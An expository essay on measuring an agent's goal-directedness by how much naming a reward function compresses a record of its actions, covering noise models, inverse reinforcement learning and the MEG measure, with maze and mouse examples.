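# Compressing an agent's actions with a reward function, compared with goal-free models of its behaviour

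## What it means to shorten a record of actions by naming a goal

Compressing an agent's actions with a reward function means recording what the agent did in fewer symbols by first stating its goal. An agent here is anything that acts step by step in some surroundings, such as a robot, a mouse or a chess program. Suppose a robot crosses a maze of 64 squares in 20 moves. We could record every move (up, up, left, and so on), or record only that the robot went from its starting square to the exit by the shortest path. If only one path is shortest, anyone with a map of the maze can work out all 20 moves from the second record. We can also calculate how much shorter that record is, and whether a description without a goal could have been just as short.

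Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, has standard terms for the parts of the example. The state is the square the robot is on, and the action is the move it makes there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as going left nine times in ten at a particular fork. A reward function assigns a number to each state, say 1 for the exit and 0 for every other square. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can, and later reward usually counts for a little less, so shorter paths to the exit are better. The rules of the environment determine which state follows each action. For example, moving up takes the robot one square up unless there is a wall. Anyone who knows the rules and the reward function can compute the best action in every square, which is why one sentence can replace a list of 20 moves.

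### From probabilities to bits

With four possible moves, the simplest code gives each a two-digit binary codeword (00, 01, 10 or 11). Every step takes 2 bits, so the robot's log takes 40. This is the uniform code, which suits someone who expects all four moves equally often.

An observer who expects "up" half the time, "left" a quarter of the time and the other two an eighth each can do better with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can cut up the stream of digits without separators. Short codewords are scarce, though. Giving "up" the codeword 0 uses up every string that starts with 0, which is half of all strings, and in general a codeword of length *l* uses up a share of 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, and probabilities obey the same limit. So every set of probabilities yields a set of code lengths:

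$$L(\text{action}) = -\log_2 p(\text{action})$$

If the observer's expectations are right, this code uses 1.75 bits per step on average. If the robot instead picks each move equally often, it uses 2.25, more than the plain two-digit code. The codelength of a whole record is the sum of the codelengths of its steps. This sum need not be a whole number, but a sender who encodes the entire record at once can get within two bits of it. Some papers use natural logarithms and measure codelength in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A choice among four equally likely moves takes 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats.

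Sender and receiver may also share side information, which is knowledge that is not included in the codelength. It is written to the right of a bar, as in L(actions | states). For the robot, it includes the map of the maze and the square the robot stands on before each move. The receiver must decode each action before learning the next square. In a maze without chance events, two successive squares determine the move between them, so a receiver who got all the squares at once would need no bits for the actions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) sets up its probabilities in the same way, with each output of a system depending only on the inputs and outputs so far. If the floor is slippery and sometimes throws the robot sideways, the slips are side information too, and the codelength covers only the robot's choices.

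The receiver also needs a procedure for turning a reward into behaviour, and that procedure can take many bytes to describe. For example, a 100-byte routine might recognise checkmate, a 50,000-byte program might use it to train a chess player by self-play, and the trained network might fill a billion bytes. If both sides already have the training program, the sender can convey how the player moves in 100 bytes. Otherwise, the sender needs about 50,000. In both cases the receiver can rebuild the network without being sent the billion bytes. Rebuilding it may take a year of computing, but a codelength does not include computing time.

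### The compression gain

The compression gain compares two ways of sending the same record:

$$G = L(\text{actions} \mid \text{states, baseline}) - \big[\,L(\text{reward}) + L(\text{actions} \mid \text{states, rules, reward})\,\big]$$

The first term is the codelength under a goal-free baseline, meaning any model of the actions that doesn't refer to a reward. The bracket is the total length of the reward-conditioned code, which is the number of bits needed to specify the reward plus the number needed to record the actions once the receiver knows the reward. Specifying the robot's exit takes 6 bits, because it is one of 64 squares. If the sender and receiver agree that the robot takes the best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three with probability 1/30, then recording a best move takes 0.15 bits and recording any other move takes 4.9.

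| Record of 20 moves | Uniform code | Naming the exit | Actions, given the exit | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 best moves | 40 | 6 | 3.0 | +31 |
| 18 best moves, 2 strays | 40 | 6 | 12.5 | +21 |
| 5 best moves, 15 others | 40 | 6 | 74.4 | −40 |

The robot in the last row moves toward the exit about as often as it would by chance. A sender who noticed this could lower the 0.9 to 0.25, which would turn the reward-conditioned code into the uniform code and raise G to −6. G would still be negative because the sender would have to name a goal that doesn't help predict the robot's actions.

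A positive G means that naming the goal saves more bits than it takes to state. At zero the two descriptions are equally long, and a negative G means that the goal-free one is shorter. Orseau and his co-authors discuss three informal cases, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that illustrate these outcomes. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor account of a falling stone, because one must still explain why the path is a parabola, and Newton's laws give the path directly. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is colder than the setting, heat" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is a purely reactive device, since it picks moves without search, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

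G can also be read as odds. Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" descriptions equal prior probability and apply Bayes' rule, so the odds in favour of "agent" are the ratio of the probabilities that the two kinds of description give to the observed outputs. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the difference in codelength, G, so each extra bit doubles the odds. The first robot's 31 bits amount to odds of about two billion to one, but only against random moves. A third description, left out of the comparison, might give the outputs a higher probability than either, so a value of G is always relative to one reward and one baseline. Some measures fix the baseline in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024), for example, subtracts the predictive accuracy of the uniform distribution.

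The term L(reward) must be counted, even though a goal takes few words to state, because one can make any set of moves optimal by rewarding the agent for exactly those moves. A note in Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) illustrates the same problem with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. One could give each picture a proper name and send only the name, such as "F", but the naming system must cover every possible picture, so the names need up to 900 bits. For the robot, marking one of four moves on each of the 20 squares along its path takes 40 bits, so the reward becomes a copy of the log and G falls to −3.

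A reward of zero everywhere has about the shortest description of any reward, but it doesn't shorten the record either. Every policy is optimal for it, so it leaves all four moves equally likely.

### Where the idea comes from

In machine learning, the claim that rewards are short goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which posed the problem of recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's reason for wanting the reward instead of the policy, which is that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Later work has mostly started from this claim. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the reward function as "often considered the most succinct description of a task", and a McGill University lecture (2024) lists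 the claim under "presupposition". That label seems right, because the claim is about length and none of these statements comes with a count of bits. The claim also concerns the task, whereas G concerns one agent's record, which may contain much besides the task.

Ng and Russell faced a problem they call degeneracy, in which many different rewards, including the all-zero reward, make the same policy optimal. They addressed it with two heuristics. They prefer rewards under which the best action beats the runner-up by a wide margin, and they penalise the size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. Both heuristics have rough counterparts in the bracket above. A reward that leaves several actions tied spreads the probability among them, which lengthens the record of the actions, and a reward with many non-zero entries needs a longer description.

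Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could follow the program's instructions line by line (the design stance) or trace the currents through the circuits (the physical stance), but neither was practical with the best machines of the day. The player could instead take the intentional stance, which means crediting the computer with information and goals and working out its most rational move. People likewise predict which way a mouse will go when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without having studied mice in mazes. Dennett treats the choice of stance as pragmatic, and a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's attempt to predict it. The abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) extends the term "intentional system" to any system that the intentional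 stance predicts, "whatever its innards".

G likewise depends only on an agent's behaviour, not on its internal workings. Two programs can play the same perfect game of tic-tac-toe, one by searching through all continuations and the other by looking up its moves in a table. Only the first would still win if the winning conditions changed, but their records on the original game are identical, and so are their gains. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a formal paper in Dennett's tradition, also considers only outward behaviour. It treats the stance as optional and expects that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

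Twenty years after his chess-computer example, Dennett put the point in terms of bits. Sending a picture of 900 dots one by one, as a "bit map", takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars with a few flaws, it takes fewer bits to send "ten black, then ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map. In the maze, the uniform code is the bit map and the robot's stray moves are the exceptions. In chess, he writes, the intentional stance "can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves". If the move played always lies in the remaining tenth, this saves log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3, bits per move compared with a uniform code over the legal moves.

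Dennett's most striking example is a chess computer built inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by one fixed rule. He calls it a "stupendous" compression to guess White's best move instead of computing a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand generations. The guess saves computation, but naming a goal cannot shorten the record for a receiver who already has the starting grid. The rule is deterministic, so with unlimited time that receiver could derive every move from the grid and would need no further bits. G therefore captures only part of Dennett's case for attributing goals, since much of his case rests on predictions that people can make in the time they have.

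Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have proposed that an agent is goal-directed if a short reward function accounts for its behaviour. They compare a simple reward with a lookup table, which lists an action for every state. For the 64-square maze, the table takes 128 bits and naming the exit takes 6. Doubling the size of the maze doubles the table but adds only one bit to the name of the exit. On this view, a policy has a goal if it follows from a short reward, and has none if its reward must be as long as the table. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) sets out a measure by Kosoy that has nearly the same form as G. For a given utility function and environment, it takes the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the agent's, then subtracts the length of the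 shortest program for the utility function and environment together. The score is the largest difference over all such pairs, and policies without structure score near zero. Unlike G, the measure applies to a complete policy instead of a finite record and counts the length of the environment's rules, and nobody can compute its shortest programs in general.

*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, a forum post, makes a cruder comparison. It scores how well a goal explains a system's behaviour and how well a simple mechanical model does, then takes the difference. As with G, the result can be positive or negative, and a value near zero can mean that both explanations are good or that both are bad. A commenter objected that the formulas were arbitrary, because adding a constant to the values of all actions changes the score but not the agent's preferences. That objection doesn't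 apply to codelength, because the constant does not change which actions are best and the logarithm comes from counting bits. The baseline and the language for naming rewards are still free choices, however.

The standard objection to treating a short description as a sign of goals shows how much the baseline matters. A policy that always chooses action A has an extremely short description, but hardly anyone would call it goal-directed. The agent does nothing to make sure it can still perform A if something gets in the way, and its supposed goal concerns only its own output, not the state of the world. Suppose the robot moves "up" 20 times in a row, bumping into a wall most of the time. Naming a reward of 1 for every "up" takes 2 bits, since there are four such rewards, and encoding the actions then takes 3 bits. Against the uniform code, G is therefore 35 bits, 4 more than for the robot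 that solved the maze. The uniform code could be replaced with an equally simple goal-free code that names one move and gives it a probability of 0.9 at each step. This code also takes 5 bits in total, so the wall-bumper's gain drops to zero. The maze-solver keeps its 31-bit gain as long as no one direction makes up more than half of its path, since "always the same move" describes such a path worse than random choice does.

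## Encoding actions as near-optimal play for a reward

To decode moves from the name of an exit, a receiver has to turn that name into a probability for every move in every square. The sender names a reward, and the receiver works out how good each action is in each state under that reward. A noise model converts those values into probabilities, which determine the codeword lengths. In the maze example, both sides skipped the middle of this procedure by agreeing that the robot takes the best move with probability 0.9. A poor noise model can add far more bits to the message than naming the exit does.

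### Solving for the reward

The value of an action, written Q, is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. This is the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here *s'* is the next state, γ is the discount on later reward, and 𝔼 is an average over any chance events. Suppose entering the exit gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. In a square next to the exit, moving into the exit has value 1. The best move has value 0.9 from two moves away, 0.81 from three, and about 0.135 from 20. The receiver calculates the values of the moves in every square, working outward from the exit, then reads off the best move in each.

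If the robot never made a mistake and never had two equally good moves, the record would need no further bits. But a code that assumes perfect play gives mistakes zero probability and therefore no codeword, so it could not encode a record containing even one mistake. The noise model prevents this by giving mistakes a nonzero probability.

### A constant chance of a slip

An epsilon-greedy agent takes a best action except for a fixed probability ε of doing something else. Orseau and colleagues define ε as the total probability of the actions that are not best. In the more common definition, ε is the probability that the agent picks at random, and a random pick can still be the best action. For example, a four-action agent that picks at random 10% of the time takes the best action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. Its ε is 0.1 under the common definition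 and 0.075 under theirs.

Nobody has to agree on ε in advance, because the code can average over all its possible values. Take a record of *T* steps in which the agent chose the best action *m* times, and suppose for now that every state has a single best action. For a given ε, the probability of the choices between "best" and "not best" is (1−ε)<sup>m</sup>ε<sup>T−m</sup>. Weighting all values of ε from 0 to 1 equally gives a Beta integral:

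$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^m\,\varepsilon^{T-m}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}}$$

One can get this result without calculus. If a marker and then *T* balls are dropped at random on a line of length 1, the marker is equally likely to take any of the *T*+1 places in the order, so the chance that exactly *m* balls land to its right is 1/(*T*+1). There are $\binom{T}{m}$ equally likely ways to pick which balls those are, so the probability of one particular sequence is $\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{m}}$.

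Taking logarithms, and writing *b<sub>k</sub>* for the number of equally good best actions at step *k*, we get the length of the whole record:

$$L = \log_2(T+1) + \log_2\binom{T}{m} + \sum_{\text{best}} \log_2 b_k + \sum_{\text{slips}} \log_2(4-b_k)$$

The terms are, in order, the number of bits needed to state how many slips there were, at which steps they happened, which of the tied best actions the agent took, and which wrong action it took when it slipped. In a flawless run with a unique best action at every step, only the log<sub>2</sub>(*T*+1) term remains, which is 4.4 bits for 20 steps and 10 bits for 1,000.

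The same formula can be applied one step at a time, as a receiver needs in order to decode the actions. After *m* best actions in *n* steps, the probability that the next action is best is (*m*+1)/(*n*+2). If every action is best, these probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the product of the first *T* is 1/(*T*+1). The first action then takes one bit to encode, and the twentieth takes 0.07 bits.

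| Record of 20 moves | Bits with the best move fixed at 0.9 | Bits when averaging over ε |
|---|---|---|
| 20 best moves | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 18 best moves, 2 strays | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| 5 best moves, 15 others | 74.4 | 42.1 |

Averaging over ε makes the message slightly longer when 0.9 was a good guess and much shorter when it was a bad one. The last record takes 42.1 bits, close to the 40 bits of the uniform code, so the robot that ignores the exit no longer produces a very long message. The extra length from not knowing ε also grows slowly as the record gets longer. If the agent with probabilities 0.925 and 0.025 slips 75 times in 1,000 steps, the averaged code takes about 509 bits, compared with 503 for a sender who knew ε beforehand and 2,000 for the uniform code.

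In the long run, the epsilon-greedy code uses 0.35 nats per step to encode this agent's actions, about 1.04 fewer than the uniform code's 1.39. This 0.35 comes from the agent's own randomness, which no code that uses only the states can remove.

### Slips that depend on what they cost

People make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal than when one of them is a disaster. A soft-optimal policy has this property. It comes from giving the agent a bonus for randomness on top of its reward, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. The Bellman equation changes in one place, where a softened maximum replaces the maximum:

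$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\big], \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

With a fixed number of steps, the receiver computes these from the last step back to the first, as before. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is close to the largest value when one action is worth much more than the others, and somewhat above it when several actions are worth nearly as much as the best one. For β = 1, two actions worth 10 and 0 give 10.00005, and two actions worth 0 each give 0.69.

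The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the agent reacts to differences in value. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows, probability concentrates on the best actions, and a negative β describes an agent that seeks out the worst ones. Multiplying every reward by 2 has the same effect as doubling β, so the sender needs to encode only one of β and the reward scale.

Fixing β at a convenient value is therefore a mistake, as an example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows. A mouse always goes to the cheese, and the reward is +1 for reaching it and −1 for missing it. With β fixed at 1, encoding each choice takes 0.13 nats. Doubling both rewards lowers this to 0.018 nats, although the mouse behaves as before. Fitting β to the behaviour removes the difference. For a mouse that goes to the cheese only 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, about 0.69, and the code saves 0.19 of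 the 0.69 nats that a uniform code needs for a choice between two options.

According to the same work, codelength is smallest at the β for which the soft-optimal agent earns, on average, as much reward as the recorded agent did. Codelength has only one local minimum in β, so a computer can find it easily.

### When one slip is a disaster

The formula for π also gives an action's codeword length, β(V − Q) nats, which grows without limit in proportion to how bad the action is. The epsilon-greedy code uses the same length for every mistake. This difference hardly matters for an agent that makes worse mistakes less often, but it matters a great deal for one whose mistakes don't depend on their consequences.

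The same agent, with probabilities 0.925 and 0.025, now faces a one-step problem. The best action is worth 0 and two of the others are worth −1. The table gives the best-fitting β for different values of the fourth action.

| Value of the worst action | Best β | Probability the code gives the best action | Nats saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6 | 0.925 | 1.04 |
| −10 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
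| −100 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

In the first row all mistakes are equally bad and the soft-optimal code fits exactly. In the last row the agent's behaviour is unchanged, but one of its mistakes, made on one step in 40, now loses 100 units of reward. A soft-optimal agent with a β of 3.6 would almost never make that mistake, and encoding it at that β would take 361 nats. The best compromise is a β close to zero, which shortens the code for that mistake but makes the three other actions nearly equally likely. The code then gives the best action a probability of one third, although the agent takes it more than nine times in ten. The condition on average reward also gives a β close to zero, because a few of these large losses lower the agent's average reward so much that only a nearly random soft-optimal agent would match it.

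This is probably why the MEG score in a gridworld with a cliff was 37.8 nats for an optimal agent and 2.4 for one that slipped a tenth of the time.

Discounting alone can cause a milder misfit. Some researchers apply the exponential formula to ordinary values instead of softened ones and call the result a Boltzmann-rational policy. Next to the maze's exit, the best move is worth 0.19 more than a step backwards, but 20 moves away it is worth only 0.026 more. A β that gives sharp predictions at the exit therefore gives vague ones at the start, even if the robot slips equally often in both places.

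The epsilon-greedy code has the opposite weakness, because it uses the same slip rate for every decision. For example, half of an agent's decisions might matter greatly while the other half make almost no difference. If the agent always gets the important ones right and chooses among four actions at random in the others, a soft-optimal code with a suitable β saves 0.69 nats per step, the maximum possible, while an epsilon-greedy code saves 0.31.

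Psychologists have met the same problem in experiments where a subject classifies images or sounds. They call an error that has nothing to do with the stimulus a lapse, and *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* notes that lapses show up most clearly on easy trials. Leaving them out can bias the estimate of how sensitive the subject is, much as the disaster above pulls β towards zero. *Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* combines the two kinds of noise for a choice among four actions:

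$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\varepsilon}{4} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

With ε = 0.1 and a very large β, this gives exactly 0.925 and 0.025, however bad the worst action is. A code based on this model saves the full 1.04 nats in every row of the table, minus a few bits for the second noise parameter. The drawback is that the model can explain too many errors as lapses. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* warns that a model without lapses may underrate a subject's decision strategy, while a model with them may overrate it by attributing poor decisions to inattention. Its remedy is to limit the lapse rate with a prior. Even without such a prior, minimising codelength partly limits the use of lapses, because each error explained as a lapse still takes bits to encode.

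The wrong noise model can also lead the sender to the wrong reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares how much error in the assumed noise each model tolerates before the inferred reward misleads. The assumption of perfect play tolerates none, Boltzmann rationality tolerates many kinds of error, and the soft-optimal model falls between them. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a Boltzmann model with the wrong β can still yield a reward that ranks policies correctly. The wrong β still makes the code longer, though. In the first row of the table, halving β leaves the best action unchanged but adds 0.19 nats to every step.

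### Several good routes

The best move is usually unique in a maze of narrow corridors, but often not on an open floor. Suppose the 64 squares form an 8-by-8 room without inner walls, and the robot crosses from one corner to the opposite one in 14 moves. As long as it still has to go both up and left, both moves are equally good, and telling the receiver which one it took takes 1 bit. Specifying these choices takes 7 bits if the robot follows one wall and then the next, because it has no choice left after the first seven moves, and 13 bits if it zigzags. The uniform code takes 28 bits for the crossing, and naming the exit and allowing for slips takes about 10, so the gain is between 5 and 11 bits, compared with 18 if there were only one shortest path.

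Soft-optimal codes divide the probability differently. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the rules involve no chance, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward (with β = 1 and no discounting). Equally good routes are therefore equally likely. The room has 3,432 shortest routes, so with a very large β each takes 11.7 bits to encode, whether or not it zigzags. At each square, the robot favours the move that leaves more of these routes open. A proof in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes the large-β limit as an even split between the best actions, which is right for a single decision but not always for a sequence.

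When β is moderate, counting routes can make the soft-optimal agent favour the worse action. Suppose a left turn leads to one route worth 1, and a right turn leads to 20 routes worth 0 each. At β = 1 the soft-optimal agent turns right with probability 0.88, because the 20 routes together outweigh the single better one. A Boltzmann-rational agent would turn left with probability 0.73. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that maximum-entropy policies can give suboptimal actions a higher probability than optimal ones, while Boltzmann-rational policies never do. Which model gives the shorter code depends on whether the agent tends to choose actions that keep more routes open.

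The rule about whole routes fails once the environment has chance events, and only the recursion then gives a sensible code for the agent's own choices. Suppose a safe path is worth 8, and a shortcut is worth 10 half the time and −100 otherwise. Weighting each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward gives the shortcut a probability of 0.79, as if the agent could control the chance event. The recursion averages over chance before it takes exponentials, so it values the shortcut at −45 and gives it a probability near zero.

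### Changes of goal

An agent may head for one exit and then turn to another. A code that names a single goal treats every move after the change as a mistake. Orseau and colleagues handle this with a switching prior, a technique from data compression. The receiver keeps a weight for each possible goal. After each action, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the goals that predicted the action well. It then multiplies every weight by *t*/(*t*+1), where *t* is the number of steps so far, and spreads the remaining 1/(*t*+1) over all goals in proportion to their starting weights. No weight ever reaches zero, so the weight of an abandoned goal can rise again if the agent returns to it.

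If the agent never changes its goal, this takes at most log<sub>2</sub>(*t*+1) bits, for the same reason as the flawless run above. Each switch takes about log<sub>2</sub>(*t*+1) bits for its timing, plus the bits needed to name the new goal. For the maze with 64 possible exits, a switch at move 100 takes 12.7 bits. A move that looks wrong for the old exit and right for the new one takes 4.9 bits before the switch and 0.15 after it, so three such moves save more bits than the switch takes. For one trajectory that changed targets in the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, allowing switches cut the record from 92 nats to 30.

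The device doesn't combine well with the integral over ε, so they replaced the integral with an average over 50 evenly spaced values of ε. This adds at most 5.6 bits, though they expect the result to get worse after a few hundred steps.

A code that switches goals at every step merely lists the agent's moves, and the bits needed to encode each switch make it longer than the uniform code.

### What the sender pays for

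The sender must first encode the reward. Naming one exit out of 64 takes 6 bits, but the sender can instead average over all the exits, as the formula of Orseau and colleagues does. If two exits lie in the same direction and predict the moves equally well, their probabilities add up, and the sender saves up to 1 bit by not specifying which one the robot was heading for. For an unlimited class of rewards, they propose weights that halve with every extra bit in the shortest program that computes the reward. A reward with a 500-bit program then takes 500 bits to encode.

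Averaging over the noise parameter ε automatically accounts for the bits needed to specify it. MEG instead uses whichever β fits best and doesn't count the bits needed to specify it, which is reasonable for a measure that applies to a complete policy. On a finite record, specifying β takes a few bits, and ignoring them makes a short record look more purposeful than it is. MEG also doesn't count the bits needed to specify the utility function, even when an algorithm has searched a large class of them for the best fit.

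The rules of the environment add nothing to the message if the receiver already knows them. If the receiver lacks the map of the maze, the sender must state which of the 112 borders between neighbouring squares have walls. At 1 bit each, this far exceeds the gain from a single crossing. G is still −4 bits after three flawless 20-move crossings to the same exit, and a fourth raises it to +36. The message must also include the agent's beliefs if they differ from the facts. Otherwise, the sender could make any behaviour look rational by supposing that the agent expects a catastrophe from every move it didn't make.

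If the receiver doesn't already have the planner, the length of its program must be added to the reward-conditioned code. The comparison can also be biased if only one side is penalised for computing time. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that penalises goal-free descriptions for slow computation, and they observe that the reward-conditioned code would still use the Bellman equation without penalty, so everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of the reward twice. This is a rough correction with no derivation, and it can't be right in general, since two rewards of the same length may need very different amounts of planning.

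### Rewards that copy the behaviour

A reward can copy the behaviour of any agent that always does the same thing in the same state, as it copied the robot's log. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a stronger result for soft-optimal agents, which covers random behaviour too. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and define the reward as

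$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Suppose that V is zero in every state. Then Q equals *r*, and e<sup>βQ</sup> equals π(*a*|*s*). These probabilities sum to 1 over the actions, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so V is indeed zero. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore π itself. The reward-conditioned code predicts the agent's actions as well as any policy can, whether the agent is a chess master or a robot that turns left on every third kind of tile.

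The reward just contains the policy in another form. In the 64-square maze with four actions, π consists of 192 free numbers, which would take 960 bits to send at 5 bits each. Finding a clever description of the reward gives no advantage over describing the policy, because a short fixed program turns such a reward back into the policy. Any method that shortens the description of one therefore also shortens the description of the other.

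Cao and colleagues also find all the other rewards that lead to the same policy. V can be chosen freely in every state, and each choice gives exactly one reward. In the maze, a reward consists of 256 numbers, one for each state-action pair. The policy places 192 constraints on them, which leaves 64 free numbers. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this characterisation, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general spaces of states and actions. All these rewards produce the same action probabilities, so the action part of the record has the same length under each of them, and the sender can pick the reward with the shortest description. If the robot does play soft-optimally for the exit, some choice of the 64 numbers turns the reward table into "1 at the exit, 0 elsewhere", which takes only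 6 bits to describe. If the robot has arbitrary habits, no choice shortens the description much.

With an epsilon-greedy code, the sender can choose from even more rewards that encode the same behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such behaviour reveals which action has the highest value, but not by how much. For example, a soft-optimal code needs the size of the penalty for falling off a cliff, while an epsilon-greedy code only needs a penalty large enough that the best route avoids the cliff.

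Instead of counting the length of the reward's description, a sender can restrict what the reward may depend on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can leave out the agent's actions and allow only rewards for states. If rewards may depend on actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it writes would reveal little. With the restriction, however, no reward can predict certain behaviour, such as that of a robot that paces between two squares forever, although it could stay on either. If one square has a higher reward, the robot should stay there, and if both have the same reward, pacing is no better than standing still. Describing a reward for squares therefore cannot shorten the record. The restriction can also miss a real goal, because an agent that cares about something outside the chosen variables will score too low.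 A sender who allows every reward and counts the length of its description avoids this problem, but has to choose a language for describing rewards, and on a record of 20 moves that choice can determine the sign of G.

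## Random choice as the baseline

Random choice is the easiest goal-free baseline to compute, because the uniform code takes the same number of bits per step whatever the agent does. It is also the easiest to beat. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses this baseline for its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

### The score for a known goal

The measure starts from a utility function, which plays the part of the reward and gives each outcome a number. Agents can pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill, so the definition covers every degree. For each average utility that some policy can attain, it takes the policy that attains exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. When the agent can see the full state, these are the soft-optimal policies, one for each value of β from minus infinity to plus infinity. MEG takes whichever of them best predicts the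 agent and subtracts the accuracy of uniform choice:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π is the agent's own policy, |*A*| is the number of available actions, and the sum covers the decisions of one run. Each logarithm is a negative codelength, so MEG is the average number of nats per run that the reward-conditioned code saves over the uniform code. MEG leaves out the nats needed to specify the utility function and β, so the compression gain over the uniform code for a record of *N* runs is about *N* × MEG minus those nats.

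The paper's mouse, which goes to the cheese 80% of the time, shows where the saving of 0.19 nats reported earlier comes from. It stands in the middle of a grid and can tell whether the cheese is on its left or its right. With utilities of 1 and −1 as before, a soft-optimal mouse gets the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

which equals 0.8 when β is ln 2. Under this policy, it takes 0.22 nats to encode a trip to the cheese and 1.61 to encode a trip away from it, or 0.50 on average. The uniform code takes 0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite and the actions take no nats at all, so MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A saving of 0.19 nats looks small, but 100 runs of the first mouse give odds of over 200 million to one for "it seeks cheese" against "it tosses a coin".

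With a finite record, the same formula can be averaged over the recorded runs. The paper calls this an unbiased estimate, which is true for any fixed β, but choosing the best β after seeing the record pushes the score up. A mouse that tosses a coin has a true score of zero, but fitting β to its record gives a total saving of 0.5 to 0.7 nats on average, however many runs are recorded. This excess is harmless when β is the only adjustable number, but it becomes more serious when there are dozens.

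### What the score can and cannot be

Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves MEG unchanged because β absorbs the change of scale. Adding a constant also leaves it unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has a best β of minus infinity and scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. The paper defends this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a performance is an accident. For readers who disagree, a footnote gives the option of adding a minus sign to the score whenever the agent does worse than random. The unsigned version is right for counting bits, since "it avoids the cheese" predicts the moves as well as "it seeks the cheese" does.

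MEG is never negative, because β = 0 is always among the candidates and reproduces the uniform code. It cannot exceed the length of the uniform code, which is the sum of ln |*A*| over all decisions. For 20 choices among four moves, the limit is 27.7 nats. An agent reaches this limit by following a policy that is uniquely optimal or uniquely worst. If several policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence and scores less. Longer tasks can have higher scores, so comparisons between environments should use the score per decision.

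The score is zero for any utility that the agent cannot influence. Every policy then has the same average utility, so the most random policy with that average chooses uniformly among actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the definition on odd cases like this. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing cheese. They concede that MEG is zero here, but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. Zero is still correct as a count of nats, because naming the cheese doesn't shorten any mouse's record. Their next example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suspect that the result depends on how the model is set up, and for a class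 of utilities they are right. MEG is zero if the utility only registers being swallowed, but can reach the full 0.69 nats if the utility registers which way the mouse went.

### When the goal is unknown

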